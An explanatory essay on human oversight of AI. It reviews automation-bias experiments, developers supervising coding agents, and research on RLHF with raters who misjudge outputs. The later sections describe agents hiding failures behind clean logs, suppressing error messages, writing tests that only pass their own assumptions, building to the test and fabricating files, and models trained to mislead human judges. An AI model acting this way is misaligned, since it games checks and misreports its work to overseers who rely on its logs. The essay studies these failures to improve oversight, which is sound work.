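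To find out why a harsh mark was more persuasive when it came from an algorithm, Goulas and colleagues asked teachers to rate the source of the mark. Using a statistical analysis, they attributed about 73 per cent of the effect to the source's perceived ability and 47 per cent to its perceived responsibility. The two figures overlap, so they can't be added. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own marks, and may have been justifying those marks. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the study's finding that teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's even when the mark was harsh.

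The effect appeared among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but was not clear among the others. The differences between subgroups are uncertain, but this study does not support a school choosing its most technically confident teachers as overseers.

Every mark in the experiment was wrong, so it measured how far teachers corrected errors but not how often they would have changed correct marks to wrong ones. A teacher who habitually raises every mark would have done well on the marks that were too low. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), the same researchers registered a further study of whether context and explanations help teachers tell good AI advice from bad, which requires including both good and bad advice.

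### Professionals who knew the AI discriminated

People who know that a system is faulty may not act on that knowledge. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested this at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. They recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

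The applicants were real people who had earlier added up as many sums as they could in five minutes and had received money that they could share with the lender or keep. The professionals chose between two applicants 12 times, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third chose without help. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men and Germans.

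The researchers told each person which kind of AI they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They also showed how much weight the AI gave to each characteristic. The professionals were still as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those without AI somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led people to favour men and discriminate against Italians.

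If a tester counted each recommendation from the generic AI as wrong and each one from the fair AI as right, these overseers would have a d′ of about zero. But the researchers had told them which AI they had, so a low d′ doesn't prove that an overseer can't recognise a problem. She may recognise it and do nothing. The count would also be crude, because many of the generic AI's recommendations would have been the same without data on gender or nationality.

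The professionals had a reason not to intervene: they were paid for predicting performance, not for fairness, and most would have earned more by copying either AI than by making their own choices. In later interviews with 13 of them, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, this is closer to a failure of intentions than of knowledge.

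Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people showed aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, people chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, and they earned no more when deciding with an AI than without one. The interviewees believed they could judge a person's situation and softer qualities better than the AI, but complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right.

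### What the child-welfare staff knew

In at least one well-known case, overseers did catch wrong outputs at work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a program shows staff a risk score as they decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

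The program calculated its scores from official records. Staff could consult records too, but they had also heard what the caller said. So information about the family reached the decision by two routes:

- family's situation → official records → score
- family's situation → caller's account → staff member's judgement

A fault in how the program processes records distorts the score but doesn't affect what the worker hears on the call. A worker who has just heard about a child with unexplained injuries can see that a low score doesn't fit, and that it might be wrong because it doesn't take the call into account.

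The participants in the heart-sounds trial had only the recording, the patient's sex and age group, and where on the chest the recording was made. When the AI contradicted them, they had no information that it obviously lacked. That may be why they deferred to the AI and the hotline staff didn't, though nobody has tested this explanation. The groups also differed in other ways, since the hotline staff used the program every day and were making decisions about real children.

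It isn't enough for overseers to believe they have extra knowledge. The human resources and banking professionals believed this, but they would mostly have earned more by copying the AI. They saw the same six characteristics as the generic AI, whereas the hotline staff had specific information about the case. Expertise in the task also matters. In the chest X-ray experiment, wrong advice misled doctors from internal and emergency medicine more than it misled radiologists.

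A worker who knows what usually goes with high risk can notice that a score doesn't fit a family, even if she doesn't know whether an investigation would make the child safer. The hotline study is therefore good evidence that people can catch faulty predictions, but it doesn't test whether they understand the effects of acting on those predictions.

### Not knowing, giving way and not looking

An overseer may accept a wrong output because she lacks the knowledge to recognize the error, defers to the machine, or isn't paying attention. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, warn against relying on clinicians' vigilance to keep AI safe. Teaching clinicians about cause and effect would not fix lapses in vigilance.

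Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion instead of searching for evidence, covers two of these explanations. It includes both the nurse who never opens the patient's file because the AI has already decided and the nurse who reads the file, doubts the AI's choice and approves it anyway.

Signal detection doesn't separate the explanations either. A low d′ can come from ignorance or inattention, and a high criterion can come from deference or a reasonable belief that errors are rare. The tester has to change the task to tell these explanations apart.

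| Feature of the test | What it can separate | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs as well as wrong ones | Recognising errors from objecting to everything | Why someone fails to recognise them |
| An answer before the AI's advice (heart sounds) | Not knowing from giving way | Whether giving way was habit or reasonable trust |
| The correct answer on the page (teachers) | Ignorance of the subject from other causes | Whether the overseer ignored the answer or never read it |
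| A random label for the source (teachers) | A reaction to AI from a reaction to any advice | Whether the label changed how closely people looked |
| A warning about the fault (hiring and lending) | Not knowing about the fault from not acting on it | Whether people forgot, disagreed or put their pay first |

None of these experiments isolates the effect of not understanding causes. A tester could do so by comparing two kinds of wrong output. In the follow-up programme, some picks could be wrong for a clerical reason, such as a patient who has moved to another city, and others for a causal reason, such as a patient already booked to return for a planned operation, which a nurse's visit would not prevent. An overseer can catch the clerical errors by reading the file, but needs some understanding of what the visits change to catch the causal ones.

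The overseer would decide 20 cases of each kind without the AI's advice and 20 similar ones with it. The cases with advice would be mixed with others where the AI is right. Someone who guessed without advice would get about 10 of each 20 right. These invented results show how three overseers might differ.

| Correct decisions out of 20 | Clerical, alone | Clerical, with wrong advice | Causal, alone | Causal, with wrong advice |
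|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't understand the causes | 18 | 17 | 10 | 4 |
| Gives way to the AI | 18 | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Isn't paying attention | 12 | 5 | 11 | 5 |

All three do worse than guessing in the last column, which is often the only one an organisation has. The scores without advice are much more informative. The overseer who doesn't understand the causes reads carefully enough to catch clerical errors, but needs to learn what the visits do. The overseer who gives way to the advice already knows this. The third does badly at everything and may have too many cases.

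Results will rarely be this clear. An overseer who doesn't understand the causes has good reason to follow advice, so ignorance also leads to deference. An overseer who concentrates when working alone but stops reading once the AI is there would get the same results as one who gives way to the AI. A log of which files each person opened, and for how long, would help to distinguish these last two.

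## Overseeing agents that act in many steps

An AI agent works towards a goal through a series of actions, such as searching files, editing a program and running it. A physician who checks an AI system's reading of a heart recording judges one recommendation, and nothing happens until she decides. Someone who oversees an agent gets a long record of actions, some of which have already changed something. The overseer has to work out what caused what without having done the work herself.

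Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They conclude that to oversee agents effectively, people need to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, be able to control it, and intervene in time. Timing matters more for agents than for single recommendations, because an agent builds on its own mistakes. A small error can spread through a whole workflow and end in altered data or deleted files.

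### One coding task

Suppose patients in the hospital's follow-up programme often miss the nurse's visit. The hospital wants fewer missed visits, so it asks a coding agent to write a program that texts each patient the day before. The agent proposes a plan: read the next day's visits from the database, look up the phone numbers, send the messages, test the program and switch it on. A developer at the hospital approves the plan.

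Partway through, the messaging service rejects some phone numbers because clerks typed them with spaces, and the program stops. The agent asks for permission to change the error handling so that one bad number doesn't hold up the others. This sounds sensible, and the developer agrees. The agent then makes the program skip every number the service rejects. It writes tests that use correctly typed numbers, and all the tests pass. In its first month the program texts 800 patients and skips 200, and its log shows 800 messages and no errors.

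The hospital relies on this chain:

- request → plan → agent's edits → program → messages → missed visits

The chain can break in several places:

| What comes apart | How it happens here | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective and request | Some patients miss visits because they have other appointments, which a text won't change | Asking patients why they were out |
| Request and plan | The plan takes visit times from the database, but nurses often rearrange visits by phone | Asking a nurse |
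| Plan and actions | The plan was to text every patient, but the program skips 200 | Comparing the number of messages with the number of visits |
| Actions and tests | The tests contain no badly typed numbers | Running the program on a copy of the real records |
| Tests and real effect | The messages go out, but patients still miss visits | Texting a random half of the patients and comparing the two halves |

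The tests look like independent evidence that the program works, but the agent wrote both. Its assumption that phone numbers contain no spaces affected each of them:

- agent's assumption → program
- agent's assumption → tests

Like the parents in the school example, this common cause makes two things agree, though neither is evidence for the other. The program passes the tests whether or not the assumption is true.

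The developer could have caught the mistake when the agent asked about error handling, but she would have had to find out which numbers the service had rejected, whose they were, what the new code would do with them, and whether any later step would pick them up. Three of these answers were in different parts of the record, but the record did not show what the new code would do because the agent had not yet written it.

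### Approving one step after another

Agents often ask for permission many times in one task. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is understandable when nearly every request is harmless.

Careful overseers also make mistakes when an agent takes many steps. An overseer who judges 98 per cent of requests correctly has only a 36 per cent chance of judging 50 in a row correctly, if her mistakes are independent. Each judgement is hard because she has to remember the agent's plan, its earlier actions and the current state of the work. She is often the person who wants the task finished, which gives her a reason to approve.

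In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI system had marked, which is less than 15 seconds each. Participants often checked every answer one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Their task was simpler than overseeing an agent, whose steps depend on one another, because they could judge each answer separately.

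Asking for approval less often would reduce the number of interruptions, but each approval would then cover a longer chain of causes.

### Plans and tests in place of the work

Developers who use agents have found ways to avoid reading everything the agents produce. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025. Most were experienced programmers, and 12 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent work and did most of their checking afterwards. Several treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. One reported just looking at the plan and not caring what the agent does in between.

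Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, because test results are quicker to read than code. In the reminder example, a developer who checked only the plan and the test results would have found nothing wrong.

The developers had understandable reasons for these shortcuts. Agents produce a lot of code, and people find it harder to follow code they didn't write. One developer spent a long time working out how to change a font size. When asked to fix a mistake, the agent may also change other parts of the program, so the developer has to review everything again. Some developers did adjust their effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that other teams depended on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

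Reading every line of an agent's code doesn't guarantee that a reviewer understands it. One developer used an agent to write a feature in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier, then reviewed every line and thought the code looked legitimate. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is weak evidence if both agents learned from similar code, because they may share a wrong assumption.

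The interviews show how these developers say they work, but don't measure how many errors they miss. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to skip monitoring.

Other research gives reasons to doubt the tests themselves. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) asked four coding agents, including ones built on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to write checks from written specifications. None produced faithful checks for more than 63 per cent of the 291 tasks. Some checks demanded more than the specification did and so rejected correct programs. Others missed violations, and usually still missed them when the researchers supplied situations proven to expose them.

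Tests that people write can also be too narrow. *Building to the Test* (2026) concludes that coding agents deliver what people check rather than what people ask for. The agent must rebuild a working data table as a library (code that other programs can reuse). The 222 hidden tests run on a demonstration program that uses the library. An agent could therefore pass them by putting the right behaviour in the demonstration instead of the library, so the researchers also inspect the library.

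### More code than people can review

Unlike the interviews, a company's records can show what happens across the whole company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses 28 months of data on 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before they are merged.

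By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the earlier figure of 21.2. AI use probably caused only part of this increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that output rose to 1.46 times its earlier level. This estimate is also uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

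The number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. People did not review all of the extra work:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person's approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
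| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the increase in unreviewed pull requests because the total number of pull requests also rose. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 at the end. People left about 11 of the 100 unreviewed and about 99 of the 310, roughly nine times as many.

The cause seems to be volume rather than leniency towards AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also supports this explanation. In open-source AI projects, people typically reviewed AI-written pull requests less often, by about 8 percentage points, but the gap disappeared once the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific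 contributors were responsible for it.

One might conclude that the company never needed so much human review. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change did not rise, and He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers undo a change only after somebody notices a fault:

- fault in the code → someone notices → developer undoes the change
- less human review → fewer people notice

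Less review could let in more faults and leave more of them undiscovered. For example, nobody would undo the reminder program while its log showed no errors. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

People who do less of the work also get less practice. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called the result an irony of automation. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument, the more an automated system does, the more its operators lose their skills and awareness of what is going on, which leaves them least prepared to step in when it matters most. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and it doesn't establish which skills fade or how fast.

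Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their claims rest on quite different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| People accept wrong suggestions from machines | Experiments, mostly on systems that give one recommendation at a time |
| People are less mentally engaged when they use a language model | Early recordings of brain activity in people writing essays |
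| Developers treat plans and tests as proof | Self-report, in the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues |
| People find it hard to stay attentive while supervising agents | Self-report, in accounts by users |
| Months of overseeing agents wear down the skills that oversight needs | Inference from other kinds of automation and AI use |

The last claim, that people's skills decline as they work with agents, matters most and has the weakest support. Mitchell and colleagues describe no experiment that measures the same overseers' skills before and after a long period of working with agents. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Their reply is that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. That is a good reason to think agents are harder to oversee, but it isn't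 evidence that their overseers' skills decline.

The best-known measurements of skill loss come from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, but they used it only on some days. The researchers could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction.

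Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

The timing leaves at least two explanations open:

- arrival of AI → doctors' habits → fewer adenomas found without AI
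- passage of time → workload, season, type of patient → fewer adenomas found without AI

The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but not for workload. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), points out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI system arrived, so doctors may simply have been busier. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of skill loss and treats the result as an early signal.

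A newer trial points the other way. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

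| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times the odds in the first, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so a moderate loss is still possible. The phases came in a fixed order, so we can't fully separate the effect of AI from other changes over time in this trial either. Some inexperienced doctors also performed very few examinations in the last phase.

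Both studies measure how well doctors spot something on a screen. An overseer's knowledge of cause and effect might fade faster or more slowly than that skill, and we can't tell which from either study.

In the most relevant software experiment, Shen and Tamkin in 2026 randomly assigned 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that those with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a later test without it and did not finish the learning task significantly faster. The difference in scores was 0.74 standard deviations, which means that, if scores follow a bell curve, the average developer who learned without AI did better than about 77 per cent of those who had it. With only 52 people, though, the true difference could plausibly be from 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

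Participants who delegated the work to the AI had the lowest scores. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because participants chose how to use the AI, and those who were struggling may have delegated more. The experiment also can't show that experienced developers lose skills they already have. It suggests that someone who learns a new system through an agent may never acquire the causal model she needs to oversee the agent's work, like the developer who reviewed code in an unfamiliar language.

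In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), experienced engineers report that with AI they less often break a problem into parts before writing code, or step through a program line by line to see what each line does. Both habits help people learn which parts of a program affect which others. But engineers who do these things less often haven't necessarily lost the ability to do them.

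### When checking is easier than doing

Lost skills matter less if checking a result takes less skill than producing it, which is often true. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can check the answer 89 × 97 with one multiplication, without knowing how it was found. An overseer with a check like this does not need to reconstruct the agent's steps.

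Some software comes close to this ideal. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an agent writes proofs about programs, and a proof checker called Coq accepts or rejects each one. After a rejection, the agent gets the error message and tries again. Coq, not the agent, determines whether a proof is correct, so nobody has to follow the agent's reasoning. A developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed wanted something similar for ordinary software. People would take full responsibility for the tests, and if the tests captured everything the designers wanted, nobody would need to read the code.

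Specifying every property that matters is difficult. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that coding agents wrote and a proof tool verified against 49,280 separate conditions. In one program, the agent swapped two fields in the calculation of encryption keys. Every proof passed, and the program opened a connection to OpenSSH, a widely used program for secure connections, but the first encrypted message failed. The proofs were correct, but nobody had specified the property that the swap violated. OpenSSH exposed the mistake because its code didn't depend on the agent's assumptions.

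So checking is easiest when someone can state the whole objective in advance and test it against something that the agent didn't produce. Tasks vary a great deal in this respect:

| Task | How to check the result | Is checking easier than doing? |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that a program meets a specification | Run a proof checker | Yes, if the specification is right |
| Make a program faster without changing its results | Time it and compare its results with the old version's | Usually |
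| Stop a program from crashing | Repeat what made it crash | Usually, if the crash is repeatable |
| Add a feature to a large, old program | Read the changes and everything that depends on them | Often not |
| Reduce missed visits | Compare patients who get reminders with similar patients who don't | No |

Even an easy check covers only the result it examines. An agent might delete old patient records to make a program faster, and timing the program wouldn't reveal the deletion. To find such side effects, the overseer has to look at the agent's actions or at everything they could have changed.

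Checking is hardest when the objective is an effect on people. An agent could write the reminder program in an afternoon, but the hospital would need a trial with more than 2,000 patients to find out whether the program cuts missed visits from 25 to 20 per cent, as it would to detect the same difference in readmissions. It would also have to wait until the nurses had tried to visit all the patients.

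## Training AI on the judgements of overseers who misunderstand

The reminder program's log showed 800 messages and no errors, although the program had skipped 200 patients. Suppose the developer gave the coding agent full marks because of that log. If the company that makes the agent trains it on such ratings, the agent becomes more likely to write programs that fail in the same way, so her mistake affects more than one hospital.

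### How ratings become a training signal

Training an AI system with a reward model built from raters' choices is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The rater only says which of two pieces of work is better, but the reward model has to produce numbers. To get from one to the other, engineers assume that a rater picks the better piece more reliably when the difference in value is larger. In its simplest form, with G(x) for the value of x to the rater:

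P(rater prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G(x) − G(y)))

If x is worth 1 point more than y, the rater prefers it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is worth 2 points more, 88 per cent. Engineers use the formula in reverse, inferring a gap of 1 point when raters prefer x 73 per cent of the time. With enough comparisons, they can work out every gap. They need only the gaps, because adding the same amount to every value doesn't change which piece is best.

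This works if the rater sees everything that happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when she sees only part of it. She then compares the two cases by what she believes happened in each. The formula recovers the value of what she believes happened, but the reward model assigns that value to what the system actually did.

### The clean log

Suppose the agent can write programs in two ways. With behaviour A, 80 per cent of the programs work, and each failure puts an error in the log. With behaviour B, 60 per cent work, and failures don't produce an error. The rater reads the log and assumes a program worked if the log shows no error.

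| Out of 100 programs | Work | Fail with an error in the log | Fail with a clean log | True success rate | Rater's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Behaviour B | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Training that maximises the rater's score will replace A with B. A company that tracks progress by ratings will think the agent has improved, because the average score rises from 0.8 to 1.0, even though the share of working programs falls from 80 to 60 per cent.

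The rater has the first of these routes in her mental model but not the second:

- behaviour → result → log
- behaviour → log

She made the same kind of mistake as the people who measured illness by cost and overlooked that access to care also affects cost.

Careless mistakes do less damage than misunderstanding. If a rater understood both routes but clicked the wrong button one time in ten, she would score A at 0.74 and B at 0.58. The gap shrinks, but A still scores higher. More ratings would make that result more certain, but they would also make the wrong result more certain if the raters all trusted clean logs.

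General scepticism doesn't help either. Suppose the rater sees A and B equally often and has learned, correctly, that about 78 per cent of clean logs come from programs that work. Because she discounts every clean log by the same amount and B produces more of them, B still scores higher on average, at 0.78 against 0.62 for A. To rank the two correctly, she has to know which behaviour hides its errors. She would then value a clean log from A at 1 and one from B at 0.6, and her average scores would match the true success rates. Lang and colleagues note that, in general, training on a rater's judgements would aim at the right target if she knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, but they call this case unrealistic.

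### The belief matrix

Lang and colleagues write the rater's beliefs as a table, or matrix. Each row is something she might observe, each column is something that might have happened, and each entry is the probability she gives to that event when she sees that observation. For the rater who trusts clean logs, the matrix is:

| What she sees | Program works | Failure with an error | Hidden failure |
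|---|---|---|---|
| Clean log | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Error in the log | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In their full version, the columns are whole sequences of states, such as everything an agent did to a computer during a task. To get the believed value of an observation, multiply each probability in its row by the value of the event and add up:

believed value of an observation = Σ P(event | observation) × G(event)

If a working program is worth 1 and any failure 0, a clean log has a believed value of 1 when it convinces the overseer that the program works. Lang and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons, RLHF favours the behaviour with the highest average believed value rather than the highest average true value. They assume that the same events always produce the same observation.

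They distinguish two ways this can go wrong. In **deceptive inflation**, the system gets a better score by making the rater overestimate its behaviour more. Behaviour B is an example, since the rater overestimates it by 0.4 on average and doesn't overestimate A at all. Despite the name, the definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

In **overjustification**, the system does worse work to stop the rater underestimating it. Suppose an agent's installation always succeeds and is worth 1 if done silently. Printing a long report lowers the value to 0.8, because the report is a nuisance to read. A suspicious rater who sees no message thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that the agent installed anything. She scores the silent installation at 0.6 and the one with the report at 0.8, so training favours the report. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a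 whole weekly meeting proving that he worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that whenever RLHF prefers a worse behaviour to the best one, the preferred behaviour must show deceptive inflation (leading raters to overestimate its results), overjustification (sacrificing results to show raters it is doing well), or both. Trusting raters tend to produce deceptive inflation, and suspicious raters tend to produce overjustification.

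They also ran small simulations in which an agent installs two pieces of software. The agent can skip the second, install it normally, or install it with error messages switched off. A successful installation leaves a message, so a log without one means the agent either skipped the second piece or hid a failure. When the simulated rater thought hiding was unlikely, the agent learned to hide failures, because the rater then tended to mistake them for harmless decisions to skip the second piece. When the rater was suspicious enough, the agent stopped hiding them. Scepticism works here because success leaves a message, which it didn't in the clean-log example.

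The theory assumes that raters choose consistently according to their beliefs. Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad as those the theory predicts.

### An experiment with real raters

The best-known experiment on whether such training misleads real people is now two years old. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models and asked people to judge their answers before and after the training. They used two tasks:

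- Reading: the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had the text and three minutes per question.
- Programming: the model wrote a program to solve a problem. The judges were 10 students with experience in Python, who had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

For the reading task, the researchers trained two versions of the model. One used a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments, and the other used a reward model based on the public's preferences between chatbots. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they imitated the raters instead. A pilot study had shown that the students mostly ran a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

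| Training signal | Rise in judges' approval | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments (reading) | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Preferences between chatbots (reading) | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easiest tests (programming) | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers became more convincing but hardly more correct. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. They tried at least as hard as before, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

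Some of the changes involved causal reasoning. Before training, the reading model often defended wrong answers with obvious causal fallacies, which the judges noticed. After training, its fallacies were subtler. The programming model learned to write incorrect programs that passed every test the judges thought of. In one case, the trained model's program passed 27 per cent of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58 per cent for the untrained model's, but only the trained model's program passed the judge's own tests.

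When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for actually being correct, the models did become more correct, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. This is good evidence that the training signal caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

The models were much smaller than today's, and the judges worked under time pressure, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. The programming result is also fragile, because it comes from only ten people and barely reaches statistical significance. The experiment didn't measure the judges' mental models, so some of them may have run out of time rather than misunderstood what they were judging.

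*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* extends the concern to agents. Companies evaluate deployed agents partly by how often users approve their actions. An overseer who is tired or has lost skills may approve any plan that reads fluently. If developers treat those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make the next overseer's job harder. The paper doesn't measure this loop, but it describes recent findings on parts of it. People prefer and trust chatbots that agree with them too readily, and users of the chatbot Claude gave favourable ratings to conversations that had left their beliefs less accurate. Researchers have also observed agents concealing failures, for example by fabricating files. These findings don't show that rewarding misleading behaviour led agents to conceal failures.

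Developers can also replace human ratings with ratings from another AI system. If that system learned from the same kind of rater, it may also mistake clean logs for success.

### Correcting for what the rater believes

If engineers knew the rater's belief matrix, they might be able to correct for it. They would infer her values from her choices and beliefs, then train the system on those values instead of her scores.

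Lang and colleagues show that this can fail even with a perfectly accurate matrix. In the matrix above, the column for hidden failures contains only zeros. The rater never believes that a hidden failure has happened, so her choices don't show how bad she would think it was. They fit a value of 0 or 5 for hidden failures equally well, and an agent trained on a value of 5 would seek out hidden failures.

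The problem remains even if the overseer has some doubt. Suppose she thinks a clean log means success with probability 0.75 and a hidden failure with probability 0.25, and she scores it 0.75. That score is consistent with her valuing success at 1 and a hidden failure at 0, but also with her valuing success at 0 and a hidden failure at 3.

In general, the engineers can recover the true values only up to a constant and any change that leaves every believed value as it was:

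values that fit the choices = G + G′ + constant, where Σ P(event | observation) × G′(event) = 0 for every observation

Lang and colleagues call the possible G′ the **ambiguity**. Sometimes other knowledge removes it. For instance, they assume that the value of a whole task is the sum of the values of its steps. This assumption rules out some changes, and in their version of the long-report example it rules out all of them.

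In four simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never produced the best behaviour, while a version that accounted for the rater's beliefs did so in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these three successes to luck, because some ambiguity about the rater's values remained. They prove that without such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. When ambiguity remains, correcting for beliefs can produce a worse system than ordinary RLHF would.

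### Modelling beliefs about features

Nobody could write down a person's beliefs about every sequence of events on a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes a more realistic model, in which the rater judges a program by its features, such as whether it works or has a security hole. Each feature has a value to her, and she scores the program by adding up the values of the features she believes it has.

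In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and raters judged its attempts on video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed to be holding it. The raters gave these attempts good marks, which rewarded the wrong movement. If the engineers had known that the raters believed the hand had grasped the ball, they could have rewarded grasping instead.

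A simplified version of one of Lang and Forré's examples, with invented scores, shows how the correction works:

| Program | What the rater believes | What is true | Her score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Works | Works, has a security hole | 2 | −3 |
| Second | Works, has a security hole | Works, has a security hole | −3 | −3 |

The engineers infer from the first program that working is worth 2, and from the second that a security hole is worth −5. The first program also has a hole, which the rater missed, so they correct its score to 2 − 5 = −3. Her reaction to the hole in the second program is enough to show what she would have thought of the one she missed. If she had missed both, the engineers could not have learned her view of security holes from her scores, and the values they inferred might even have rewarded holes.

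So the raters don't have to be right every time. Lang and Forré prove that the correction works if every combination of features that can really occur can be made by adding and subtracting combinations that raters believe they see. This requires raters to recognise each kind of failure at least sometimes. A rater's causal graph could reveal early that this requirement won't be met, since someone who draws no arrow from the agent's behaviour to the log will probably never suspect a hidden failure.

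The other assumptions are harder to meet. Somebody has to know which features each program has, including the ones the rater missed. Lang and Forré suggest getting this from the internal representations of a highly capable AI model. This method doesn't need a list of the rater's features, but everything she cares about has to be expressible as a weighted sum of those representations. There is some evidence that AI models represent many human concepts this way, though not that they represent all the relevant ones.

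Somebody also has to know what the rater believed about each program, and Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal. A second model would have to miss what she misses. They suggest three ways to build it:

- show the capable model only what the rater saw, which works if she lacks information but not if she lacks skill
- instruct the model to think like a typical human evaluator, which may change its answers without changing its internal representations
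- use a version of the model from earlier in its training, which may happen to have the same blind spots as a person

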